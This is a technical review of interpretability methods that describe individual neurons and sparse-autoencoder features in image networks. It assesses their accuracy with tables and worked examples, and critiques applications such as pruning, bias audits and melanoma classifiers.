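Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Describe-and-Dissect's low CoSy scores to cropping, arguing that tight crops are hard to recognise, so the captioning model writes vague descriptions. They point out that FALCON, which also uses crops, scored poorly on CoSy too, and that Describe-and-Dissect had low AUCs even in early layers, where cropping should help most. LINE, which does not use crops, had an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer they tested. They therefore question whether cropping is useful.

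Bai and colleagues had added crops to catch small details, though they kept the whole photographs as well.

Comparing Describe-and-Dissect with LINE doesn't show whether cropping harms the descriptions, because LINE also works without captions and revises its answers. Describe-and-Dissect also matched LINE's correlation on convolutional networks, which would be surprising if cropping generally ruined the descriptions. FALCON's scores are weak evidence too, because FALCON uses only crops and builds its descriptions from existing web captions.

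A direct test would be to run Describe-and-Dissect on the same neurons with and without crops and compare the results on both CoSy and the correlation score. Neither group reports doing this. The test would ideally include early layers and neurons that respond to small details, because an average over all neurons could hide that crops help some and hurt others.

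## What do descriptions based on the strongest responses leave out?

Neuron 136 in layer 4 of an ImageNet ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng use it to show that a description based only on the highest activations can miss weaker responses, in this case the one to dog-like animals. Neuron 140 in the same layer is easier to describe because it responds to birds throughout its activation range, although the kind of bird changes with the activation.

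### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images?

Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of the ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They combined the changes in accuracy and loss, which rises when the network gives less probability to the right answer. They then ranked the photographs by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of the total change came from those at the top. The table shows averages over neurons.

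| Photographs included, from the highest activation down | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.084% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.454% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 3.526% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 14.80% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 59.49% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

MILAN uses 15 images to describe a neuron, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100. The top 15 photographs together account for only about 0.25% of the neuron's effect, even though each matters nearly nine times as much as an average one.

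These figures may exaggerate the importance of weaker activations. A neuron that outputs 2 for every photograph does not help the network tell them apart, but setting it to zero still disturbs the network each time because the later layers were trained to expect an input of 2. Replacing the activation with the neuron's average would avoid this problem. However, the gap between 0.258% and 100% is so large that a fairer measure would probably not close it.

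### Unrelated concepts and missing visual details

One neuron responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN described it only in terms of dogs. Looking at more images would probably not have helped, because the difficulty was fitting two unrelated things into one short phrase. Describe-and-Dissect has a similar weakness, since each of its candidate descriptions has to fit most of the captions.

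Captions can also omit what the images have in common, as when Describe-and-Dissect missed the line patterns of the layer 4 neuron. Bai and colleagues expect the same problem with contrast and spatial layout. A caption for a photograph of a white fence in front of dark trees will probably mention the fence and the trees, but not the contrast between them or which side the fence is on.

### Returning more than one label

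The simplest way to describe a polysemantic neuron is to give it several labels, as Describe-and-Dissect did for the neuron that responded to polka dots and metal textures. The method keeps candidate labels whose CLIP similarity to one another is below 0.81. But in the sample that Bai and colleagues checked, people's descriptions of the same neuron had an average CLIP similarity of only 0.788, so two wordings of one idea could easily count as two concepts.

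Combining the three best labels on LINE's scoreboard improved its correlation score, but the scoreboard ranks concepts by how strongly they activate the neuron. For a neuron like number 136, the top three labels could be "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled", which would omit dogs. Reading more labels therefore helps most when the unrelated concepts all activate the neuron strongly.

### Weighted sums of concepts

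Linear Explanations gives each concept a weight, so it can include concepts that activate a neuron only moderately. The predicted activation for image *x* is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c_i$, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP.

To choose the concepts, Oikarinen and Weng first fit a weighted sum over the whole concept set, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This still leaves too many concepts for a readable description, so they build a shorter sum one concept at a time. At each step, they try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would add too little. They use 70% of the images for fitting and a separate 20% for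 testing.

The sum for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To see how a weaker concept fits in, suppose the sum also contained 0.80 × dog. The weight for dog and the probabilities below are invented.

| Photograph | P(snowmobile) | P(ski) | P(sled) | P(dog) | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skier on a slope | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Dogs pulling a sled | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.53 |
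| Dog on a lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single label "ski" would predict the same activation for the dog on the lawn as for the kitchen, while the sum predicts a moderate activation for the dog and none for the kitchen.

In the automated comparison by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, allowing several concepts per neuron raised the correlation for ResNet-50 from 0.241 to 0.377, so the share of variation explained in a neuron's activations rose from roughly 6% to 14%. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced neurons' activations with predicted ones and report a score more than three times that of earlier methods. But the best earlier score was 0.022 out of 1, and three times that is only 0.066.

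The drawback is that the reader gets a list of up to ten weighted terms instead of a phrase. The terms also come from a concept set, so the method cannot name a property that the set lacks. It would help with the missing line patterns only if the set included them and SigLIP could recognise them.

### Logical combinations of concepts

Weighted sums cannot easily express conditions. The neuron used to introduce MILAN responded to grass only when animals were nearby, but a sum with a positive weight for "grass" also predicts some response to an empty lawn. A logical formula can express the condition, and "grass and animal" would fit in INVERT because its formulas apply to whole images.

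Compositional Explanations applies its formulas to pixels instead. For example, "(cat or car) and white" covers the white pixels of cats and cars. "Grass and animal" would cover almost nothing, because a pixel rarely shows both. Like Network Dissection, the method scores each formula by its IoU with the neuron's mask.

Checking every formula takes too long. With the settings of the original 2020 study, it would require about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Researchers have therefore used beam search, which extends only the best few formulas at each length and can miss the best one overall. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, illustrate their calculations with three concepts and six pixels. Combining those concepts shows how beam search can fail:

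| Mask | Pixels 1 to 6 | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | |
| A | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 2/5 |
| B | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 2/4 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 2/5 |
| A and B | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2/3 |
| C and not A | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1/3 |
| (C and not A) or B | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | **3/4** |

The best formula with three concepts is "(C and not A) or B". To reach it, the search has to keep "C and not A", which scores only 1/3. A beam search that keeps the three best formulas at each length drops "C and not A" and ends with "A and B".

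La Rosa and Gilpin avoid this by calculating the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. If that limit is below the best score already found, the search can safely discard the partial formula. The limits come from pixel counts, which take much less computation to combine than masks. Suppose 40 active pixels in an image carry more than one label. A partial formula covers 30 of them, and a new concept covers 20. The formula that joins the two with "or" covers between 30 and 40 of those pixels, and the one that joins them with "and" covers between 10 and 20. For pixels with only one label, the counts give the exact result.

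This search finds the formula with the highest IoU in about the same time as an exhaustive beam search. It showed that when concepts overlap, 10–40% of the explanations from beam search do not have the highest possible IoU.

The guarantee applies only to formulas up to a chosen length that use each concept once, add concepts one at a time and join them with "or", "and" or "and not". It also depends on the labels, because every concept needs a mask, drawn by people or another model, showing where it appears in each image. If the right concept has no mask, the method returns a wrong formula that has the highest IoU of those available, and even that IoU may be low. The method can describe moderate activations, because a researcher can choose any range of activations for the neuron's mask. For neuron 136, a researcher could search for one formula for the high activations and another for the lower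 ones.

### Splitting a layer into features

These remedies all make the description longer, but the problem may be that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe. Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of neurons matched far fewer concepts than single neurons did. Some particular mixtures could still be better than single neurons, and a sparse autoencoder is one way to look for them.

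Suppose a layer has three neurons. Dog faces produce activations (4, 3, 0) and cupcakes produce (4, 0, 3). The first neuron outputs 4 for both, so its activation cannot distinguish them, but the whole layer's activations can. An autoencoder could learn one feature with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and another with direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). A dog face would then activate the first feature at 5 and the second at 0, and a cupcake would do the reverse.

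In general, the autoencoder approximates the layer's activations *e* as a sum of feature directions $d_k$, each multiplied by the feature's activation $z_k$, plus a constant vector *b*:

$$e \approx \hat e = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Training reduces the error between $e$ and $\hat e$ while keeping most of the $z_k$ at or near zero. A common loss is $\|e-\hat e\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k |z_k|$, where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. There are usually many more features than neurons, so each feature can be more specific.

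One can describe a feature, like a neuron, from its top-activating images, as Ferrando and colleagues did. A description based on a feature's top five images can likewise miss its moderate activations.

### How well do the descriptions predict a feature's activations?

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a test from language models to measure this. They trained autoencoders with 12,288 features on the patch vectors of three vision transformers: DINOv2, an ordinary ViT and SigLIP. They then tested 200 features in each setting as follows:

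1. They find the ten top-activating images for a feature and five random images, and divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid.
2. LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model, captions every square.
3. An explainer receives the captions for five of the top images, along with the feature's activation for each square on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes one sentence about what activates the feature.
4. A simulator receives this sentence and the captions for the other five top images and the five random ones. It predicts the activation for each of the 160 squares.
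5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The explainer and the simulator were the same language model from Google's Gemma family. Chiaburu and colleagues tested three kinds of autoencoder, each in nine settings, on bird photographs, part of ImageNet and a collection of images of everyday objects. The plain version uses the penalty above. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features. Matching pursuit selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next. The last column is calculated from the nine separate results.

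| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Lowest score | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The descriptions do carry some information about the features. In one of these settings, with 100 features, the average score was 0.354 with the correct captions and −0.014 with shuffled captions. Using a larger language model did not always help. In the same setting, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.328 and one with 26 billion scored 0.327.

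Only the matching-pursuit autoencoders were very sparse. In the plain version, about 6,000 features were active for a typical patch, so the low scores may reflect how these autoencoders were trained rather than sparse features in general. Chiaburu and colleagues also chose the features with the highest average activation over all images. This probably favours features that respond to many things, which may have lowered the scores.

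They also gave the same tasks to people, 16 of whom gave usable answers. For a feature that responded to branches, the people's predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real activations, compared with 0.66 for Gemma. For one that responded to water, the correlations were 0.63 for the people and 0.88 for Gemma. Gemma's scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with the people's, but with only 14 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Results from two features with such obvious names also give little evidence of how the test works on vague ones.

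A description can score highly and still omit something that activates the feature. Gemma described one feature as responding to "green vegetation", and the description scored 0.76. It does not mention sky, although the explainer's prompt included a square of cloudy blue sky with an activation of 6, higher than the 5 for a grassy field. Half of the test images are top-activating, and other tests have shown that such a mixture makes the correlation less sensitive to overly broad descriptions. Scoring individual squares may reduce this weakness, since even a top-activating image contains squares that do not show the concept.

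Captioning each square also brings back the problem of lost visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe textures, shapes and colours, but they still say captioning may be a form of lossy compression. Each caption covers only one square, so a feature that depends on the layout of the whole picture would be hard to identify. The researchers suggest giving the images directly to a newer multimodal model.

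### Adding heatmaps to the images

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o images in which patches were more visible the more strongly they activated a neuron. This gave the model both the image and the neuron's activations without captions. To test a description such as "concept related to lamps", they used Grounded SAM 2, which outlines a named object in an image. They predicted an activation of 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, then correlated these values with the real activations. This works for lamps, but "strong contrast" or "on the left" would be difficult to outline. The neurons were in the part of LLaVA 1.5 that processes image and text together, not in a separate image network.

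Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, used heatmaps to describe features related to spatial layout. They fine-tuned sparse autoencoders on the language model inside LLaVA-MORE, a model that answers questions about images. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to five top-activating samples, each with an image and a question, and it wrote one sentence about the feature. They then tested whether it could distinguish other samples that activated the feature from random ones, and used the F1 score as a measure of confidence in the description. Descriptions such as "facing direction relations" and "beside or next to relations between objects" each scored 0.8.

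Adding heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure in the same words, so the two reports should count as one result. Neither paper gives the number of features behind it. Unlike the heatmaps that Ferrando and colleagues used, these mark where the attention heads that contribute most to the feature attend, not where the feature itself is active.

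The gain may not come entirely from better descriptions. GPT-4o-mini also received heatmaps when it classified the test samples, which could have made classification easier even with the same description. Using heatmaps to write the descriptions but not to test them would separate the two effects. It is also better to check the descriptions without heatmaps because heatmaps sometimes led to wrong descriptions in Ferrando and colleagues' study.

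### Are features easier to describe than neurons?

Earlier studies disagree about whether features are easier to interpret than neurons. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the two directly, using DINOv2 and the bird photographs. They applied their test to the features of a plain autoencoder and to the individual coordinates of DINOv2's patch vectors, which are the transformer's equivalent of neurons.

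| Layer | Features | Individual coordinates | Coordinates without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.297 | 181 |
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.277 | 167 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 127 |
| Final | 0.349 | 0.276 | 2 |

The features scored higher than the coordinates in every layer, but only the final layer allows a clear comparison. There, the features scored 0.349 and the coordinates 0.276, for one network and one kind of photograph. In the other layers, most coordinates had no score because the predicted and real activations were both zero for every square. If the test covered 200 coordinates per layer, as it did for features, the average for layer 2 comes from only 19 of them. It is odd that even top-activating images would count as zero, which suggests that the scale from 0 to 10 does not suit these coordinates well.

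The individual coordinates also scored higher than the features on a second measure, in all four layers. This monosemanticity score compares every pair of images and is higher when images that both activate a feature are similar. In the final layer it was 0.060 for the coordinates and 0.050 for the features. I would not read much into this difference, because the formula divides by the number of all image pairs, including those that do not activate the feature. If a feature has an activation of 1 for ten identical images out of 1,000 and 0 for the rest, its score is only 0.00009. A neuron with an activation of about 0.5 for all 1,000 images, whose average similarity is 0.2, scores about 0.05, although its activation barely differs between images. The score is therefore lower for features that activate rarely, as the features of a sparse autoencoder are meant to do.

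Features also leave out part of the layer. The autoencoders that Chiaburu and colleagues trained reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation in the patch vectors, so even perfect descriptions of all the features would not cover the remaining 1% to 11%. There are also many more features than coordinates to describe (12,288 compared with 384 for DINOv2).

How an autoencoder is trained can matter as much as the choice between features and neurons. Batra and colleagues trained one autoencoder for LLaVA-MORE from a random start and another from an existing autoencoder for its language model. They searched both for features related to spatial questions, then removed the ten best candidates one at a time. In the autoencoder that started from an existing one, each removal lowered accuracy on those questions by an average of 10.1 percentage points. In the one that started randomly, all ten candidates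 were active on every spatial question, and removing them made almost no difference. This shows that a feature can pass a statistical test for a concept without the model needing it for that concept. It does not show that random starts always produce poor features, because the two searches also used different selection rules. Only the autoencoder with an existing starting point could be compared with an earlier version of itself.

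## What have neuron descriptions been used for, and did they help?

Researchers have used neuron descriptions to check networks for unwanted features, choose neurons to delete, and look for biases. A good result does not by itself show that the descriptions helped, because deleting neurons can improve a network for other reasons, and someone who already suspects a problem may not need a description to find it. The most informative studies therefore repeat the procedure without the descriptions, for example by choosing neurons at random.

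### Face neurons in networks trained on blurred faces

Some image datasets blur people's faces for privacy. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether networks trained on such images still contain neurons that respond to faces. They took 12 networks that other researchers had trained on a blurred version of ImageNet, and matching networks trained on the ordinary version. They used MILAN, their trained captioning method, to describe the same selection of neurons in both sets. They then selected every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", and inspected them by hand using unblurred images.

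They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary networks and 142 in the blurred ones, a third fewer. Several of the 142 seemed to respond more to women's faces or to Asian faces, though not exclusively.

A word search of MILAN's descriptions produced a shortlist of neurons, and people inspected these to decide which were face neurons. This saves a lot of work, but it misses any face neuron that MILAN described as "people" or "hats", so both counts are probably too low. The comparison still holds if MILAN missed face neurons equally often in both groups. Inspecting a random sample of the neurons the search excluded would have tested this.

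The counts show that blurring faces in the training images does not keep face neurons out of the networks. One possible reason is that ImageNet contains many dogs, and a neuron that learned from animal faces may also respond to human ones. The counts do not show whether the networks use these neurons to classify anything, or whether information about particular people leaked into them.

### Deleting neurons that respond to text

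An image network may mistake an apple labeled "iPod" for an iPod. Hernandez and colleagues built a small dataset to reproduce this weakness, using ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each. Half of the training images have the correct class name written in the top-left corner. In the 1,000 test images, the name in the corner is random and usually wrong. A ResNet18 trained on this data got 69.9% of test images right without the misleading names and 58.8% with them.

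MILAN described 1,024 of the network's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed each of these 300 neurons on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on validation images, which resemble the training images. They then deleted the neurons one after another, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. As a control, they ordered all the neurons in the same way, regardless of description.

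| Neurons deleted | Accuracy with misleading names |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 13 text neurons | 63.7% |
| 8 text neurons | 61.9% |
| Neurons from the whole network, same ordering | below 59.8% |

This is some of the best evidence that descriptions can help, since the control differs only in leaving them out. But the gain of 4.9 points is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the number of neurons, 13, by looking at the misleading test images, which someone dealing with an unknown problem would not have. The 3.1-point gain in the row with 8 neurons is a fairer estimate, because its stopping point depends only on the validation images. That gain amounts to 31 more correct answers out of 1,000, from one trained network.

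Even the larger gain recovers less than half of the lost 11.1 points. The order of removal may be part of the reason, since the procedure starts with the text neurons that the network uses least. Half of the validation images presumably have a correct name in the corner, as in training, so a neuron that the network relies on to read the names looks important and is removed last.

The researchers also knew what to search for, because they had added the text themselves. They could have found text neurons without descriptions by comparing each neuron's activation for the same photograph with and without a name in the corner, but the experiment does not include this comparison. Descriptions would be more valuable if someone who did not already suspect a problem could discover it by reading them and noticing a surprising number of text neurons. That seems quite possible here, with 300 text neurons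 out of 1,024.

### Do the words in a description predict a neuron's importance?

In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues sorted the neurons of an ImageNet ResNet18 by properties of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives or nouns. They deleted 2% of the neurons at a time in that order and measured accuracy after each step. For comparison, they deleted neurons in five random orders.

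Accuracy fell faster than in the random orders when they began with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when they began with neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". They conclude that neurons for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important to the network, and that neurons that each respond to several unrelated things are less important.

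The position of the neurons could explain much of this, because damage to an early layer affects every layer after it. Adjectives were most common in the early layers and unrelated words in the late ones. A comparison with a random order that removes the same number of neurons from each layer would test whether the adjective neurons matter for more than their position.

The researchers also suspected that neurons responding to unrelated things cause mistakes. MILAN had described one neuron in terms of both animals and vehicles, and the neuron strongly influenced predictions of "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". That ImageNet class contains amphibious vehicles, so the answer was reasonable for the pasted object. The example therefore does not show the kind of mistake the description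 was supposed to predict, although the researchers took it as a confusion between a vehicle and an animal.

### Pruning a land-cover network

Pruning means deleting neurons to make a network smaller or faster. Bai and colleagues used Describe-and-Dissect to choose which neurons to prune in Tile2Vec, a modified ResNet-18 that turns aerial photographs into vectors. Tile2Vec learns to give neighbouring patches of land similar vectors and distant patches different ones. A separate classifier, a random forest, then uses the vectors to identify 27 types of crop and land cover.

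The researchers compared the candidate descriptions of every pair of neurons in a layer and grouped neurons whose descriptions had an average CLIP similarity of at least 0.8. They called the neurons that belonged to no group uninterpretable and pruned them.

The name does not quite fit the rule. If only one neuron in a layer responded to baseball fields, the rule would remove it for lack of a partner, however clear its description. But the rule may still remove many neurons without a theme, because a neuron's five candidates will rarely match another neuron's on average if they are all different.

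The researchers compared this rule with random pruning, first training a new classifier after each pruning and then keeping the original classifier unchanged. Accuracy was 71.63% before pruning. With every neuron removed, it was 35.96%, because the classifier then always predicted "tomatoes".

| Layer | Share pruned | New classifier, random | New classifier, by description | Old classifier, random | Old classifier, by description |
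|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 69.30 | 71.07 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 68.96 | 71.54 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 27% | 70.13 | 71.75 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 59%, or 51% with the old classifier | 69.95 | 72.04 | 49.5 | 56.0 |
| 5 | 56%, or 57% with the old classifier | 70.99 | 71.76 | 56.0 | 60.5 |

Pruning by description gave higher accuracy than random pruning in all ten comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.6 points with a new classifier and by 2.5 to 6.5 points with the old one. So the descriptions carried some information about which neurons could be removed with less harm to accuracy. Each result for random pruning is a single accuracy without a spread, so the smaller differences are hard to judge, but chance is unlikely to explain an advantage in all ten comparisons.

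With a new classifier, accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original in every layer. Bai and colleagues infer that many of the network's neurons do not contribute to the classification. But the old classifier had been using those neurons, since pruning by description lowered its accuracy by 11 to 22 points in every layer but the third (right-hand columns). The new classifier could make up for the loss because the remaining neurons held much of the same information. Even randomly pruning half of layer 2 lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points.

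The practical benefit is modest. Pruning layer 1 made the network 13.63% faster, but Describe-and-Dissect takes over half a minute on a graphics card to describe each neuron. Simpler rules might work as well, such as pruning neurons that are rarely active or whose activations closely follow another neuron's. Comparing the method with one of these rules would show whether the descriptions help.

### "Fishing", "pink" and "purple"

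Bai and colleagues removed "fishing", "pink" and "purple" neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. They found these concepts by counting the words in the descriptions of the 2,048 neurons in the network's last block. "Fishing" was the most common, with 853 neurons, and another 609 had descriptions involving "pink" or "purple". They removed each group in turn and did not report retraining the network. The table gives the accuracy for each type of land cover.

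| Land cover | Nothing removed | "Fishing" removed | "Pink" or "purple" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual crop | 95.00% | 95.00% | 88.33% |
| River | 92.80% | 92.80% | 76.00% |
| Highway | 96.00% | 96.00% | 62.00% |
| Permanent crop | 90.80% | 90.80% | 18.80% |
| Forest, herbaceous vegetation, industrial, pasture, residential, sea or lake | 91.50–98.67% | unchanged | 0% |
| All images | 95.26% | 95.26% | 24.33% |

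It is surprising that 853 neurons should share the theme of fishing, and even more so that removing them all did not change the accuracy for any class. These neurons may output zero for every image. All images would then tie for the highest activation, and the software might return the first ones in the dataset. The probing dataset included ImageNet, whose first class is the tench, a fish that people tend to photograph in an angler's hands. This explanation is a guess, but one could check it in minutes by looking at the activations. If it is right, the "fishing" descriptions result from the order of the files and give no information about the neurons.

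The researchers interpret the other result as evidence of a spurious correlation, where the network uses a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. They argue that six classes depend on neurons for pink and purple, although these colours seem unrelated to land cover.

The drop shows that the network relies on the 609 neurons, but not that this reliance is spurious. Colour is ordinary evidence in a satellite image, since forests, lakes and factory roofs differ in colour. A spurious pattern stops working when circumstances change, so a test would have to change them. One could shift the tint of the images slightly, or use images from another region or season, and see whether the network fails.

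The descriptions may also be wrong for satellite images, because the probing dataset included everyday photographs. If a neuron's top-activating images are photographs of pink flowers, its description will include "pink", although the network was never trained to classify flowers. On satellite images, the same neuron may respond to a mixture of colour and texture that isn't pink. Describing the neurons again with only EuroSAT images would show whether this happens.

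"Fishing" is also not a good control for "pink" and "purple". If the 853 neurons do nothing on satellite images, only 1,195 neurons in the block can matter, and the 609 could be about half of them. Removing a random half of the working neurons might do similar damage. The six scores of exactly 0% suggest that the network assigned nearly every image to the other four classes, which can happen when a large deletion upsets the balance between its outputs. With a retrained last layer, the remaining neurons might still distinguish a forest from a pasture, as the new classifiers in the Tile2Vec study suggest.

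### Searching for biases with generated images

Zaigrajew and colleagues used LINE, which revises a description over ten rounds, to look for biases in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. They followed a test based on Salient ImageNet, which sorts the features such a network uses for a class into core features, which belong to the object, and spurious features, which don't. They tested the five most important features for each of six classes. The network relied mainly on core features for three classes and mainly on spurious features for the other three.

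LINE has been compared with DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which search for prompts whose generated images activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Both use gradients, so they need access to the network's internals, while LINE needs only the activations. DEXTER also uses a language model to keep its prompts readable.

LINE's images activated the neurons more than DEXTER's on average, but often less than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues say DiffExplainer reaches high activations through visual noise that nobody can interpret. If so, a high activation is also weak evidence that LINE explains a neuron better than DEXTER does. LINE's lead may also come partly from its newer image generator. Gradient methods often have to use older ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and LINE itself found concepts with significantly lower activations when it used that generator.

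The descriptions are more informative than the activations. The table lists the descriptions for four of the six classes, with the features in the same order for both methods.

| Class and kind of feature | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy, core | flower; daisy; daisy; daisy; daisy | sulphur-crested cockatoo; ground beetle; spiny; daisy; tick spider |
| Rifle, core | pistol; gun; rifle; gun; pistol | revolver; tripod; grand piano; gun accessory; revolver |
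| Bathing cap, spurious | child; shoulder; look; baby; population | head; swimsuit; macaque; shower cap; graduation attire |
| Seat belt, spurious | leg; face; field; railway; park | scooter mower; eye coverings; car mirror; car mirror; car mirror |

Zaigrajew and colleagues state that the two methods agree well on the classes with core features. This is roughly right for rifles, apart from the tripod and the grand piano, but for daisies the methods agree on only one feature out of five. Someone auditing the network with LINE alone might conclude that it recognises daisies by the insects on them. The cockatoo suggests that the network may be responding to a daisy's colours instead, because the bird is white with a yellow crest.

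Some of LINE's labels for the spurious features are plausible and useful. For example, a network that recognises bathing caps partly by swimsuits will probably make mistakes at a beach. Other labels are harder to interpret. LINE labels the last three seat-belt features "car mirror", while DEXTER labels them "field", "railway" and "park". Perhaps these neurons respond to scenery through a car window, though neither method produced that description. The label "shower cap" could describe the shape of a bathing cap, so we know that feature is spurious only from Salient ImageNet, not from the label.

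In this study, Zaigrajew and colleagues use the descriptions as suggestions about what to test next, not to predict which photographs the network will get wrong or to correct the network.

Agents can look for biases directly in the network's answers. Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA, their agent for describing neurons, for this too. The later agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* has instructions to find features that raise or lower a classifier's confidence in a class while the object is still present. These instructions suggest checking the setting; people's race, gender or age; technical properties such as lighting and angle; and chance correlations.

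A difference in confidence matters more directly than a hidden neuron's activation because it concerns the classifier's answer. But the agent's instructions describe its task as "to reveal biases", which assumes that some exist. An agent that settles too quickly on a hypothesis, as MAIA sometimes did, may then report a bias after one or two odd images. Running it on a classifier trained on carefully balanced data would show how often it reports a bias that isn't there.

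### Searching a whole network at once

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) makes a network's neurons searchable, so that a reader doesn't have to go through thousands of descriptions. For each neuron, SemanticLens takes about 30 top-activating images and crops them to the region most relevant to the neuron. A model such as CLIP turns the crops into vectors, and their average represents the neuron. A user can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose vectors are closest to the vector for that word. SemanticLens also measures how much each neuron contributes to each of the network's answers.

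It can also label neurons, but it picks each label from a list the user supplies rather than writing a free-form description. When no label fits, the neuron stays unlabelled and a person can inspect it.

Comparing neurons with a user's list of expected concepts proved useful when Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox" in an ImageNet ResNet-50. The list included wheels, horns and grass. Some important neurons matched nothing on it, including ones for watermarks, Indian people and palm trees. Many training photographs of oxen apparently show farmers at work in such surroundings.

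They then tested whether these features affect the network's answer, using generated images of a person, a palm tree or a cart without an ox. When an image had only one of these features, its score for "ox" was almost always lower than for real oxen (AUC above 0.98). When an image had all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time, but real oxen still scored higher in 91% of pairs of real and generated images (AUC 0.91). The features therefore have a real but limited influence. The EuroSAT study did not test whether changing the suspected feature changes the network's answer.

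The researchers extended the audit to 26 more classes and found that all of them relied on some neurons for backgrounds or other unwanted features, such as snow for "shovel". One neuron that responds to people with dark skin contributed to "steel drum". These results depend on which concepts the user calls valid. Many shovels are found in snow, but snow is a bad reason to answer "shovel" if the network should recognise a shovel in a shed.

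SemanticLens can also compare networks. For example, one ResNet-50 used the same feature for mops and for the corded coat of the komondor dog, while a version trained for longer had a separate feature for the dog.

### Medical images

Medicine is a harder setting for systems like LINE, because general language models and image generators may lack the relevant concepts. Hyland (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, describes features of MAIRA-2, a model for radiology images and text. The automatic descriptions mention pacemakers, the placement of tubes, fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and changes since an earlier scan. Hyland reports "practical and methodological challenges" and presents the findings as initial insights. The sensible medical concepts are encouraging, but showing a benefit to patients or doctors would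 take a different kind of study, such as one measuring whether the descriptions help radiologists notice the model's errors.

Dreyer and colleagues tried to repair a medical network, a VGG-16 (an older convolutional design) trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions. They searched it with a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions. Some neurons matched signs that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-white veil or irregular streaks, while others matched rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The network used plasters and red skin as strong evidence against melanoma, which could be dangerous for a melanoma patient who has either.

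They tried two repairs. The first pruned the 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer that had labels for such artefacts. The second removed training images with artefacts and retrained the network while pasting artefacts onto random images, so that the artefacts were no longer associated with one diagnosis.

Pruning and retraining both raised accuracy slightly on clean images, with melanoma detection rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. When the researchers added artefacts to the test images, the pruned network was still almost as sensitive to them as the original, and a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

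The labels were probably correct for many of the 40 neurons, but other neurons must have carried the same information. Deleting text neurons from the ResNet18 was similarly limited, recovering less than half of the lost accuracy. In the melanoma study, the labels were more useful for finding the training images that caused the problem. But the researchers had taken their list of suspected causes from earlier work on skin images, so someone who knew that work could have tried the same retraining without looking at any neurons.
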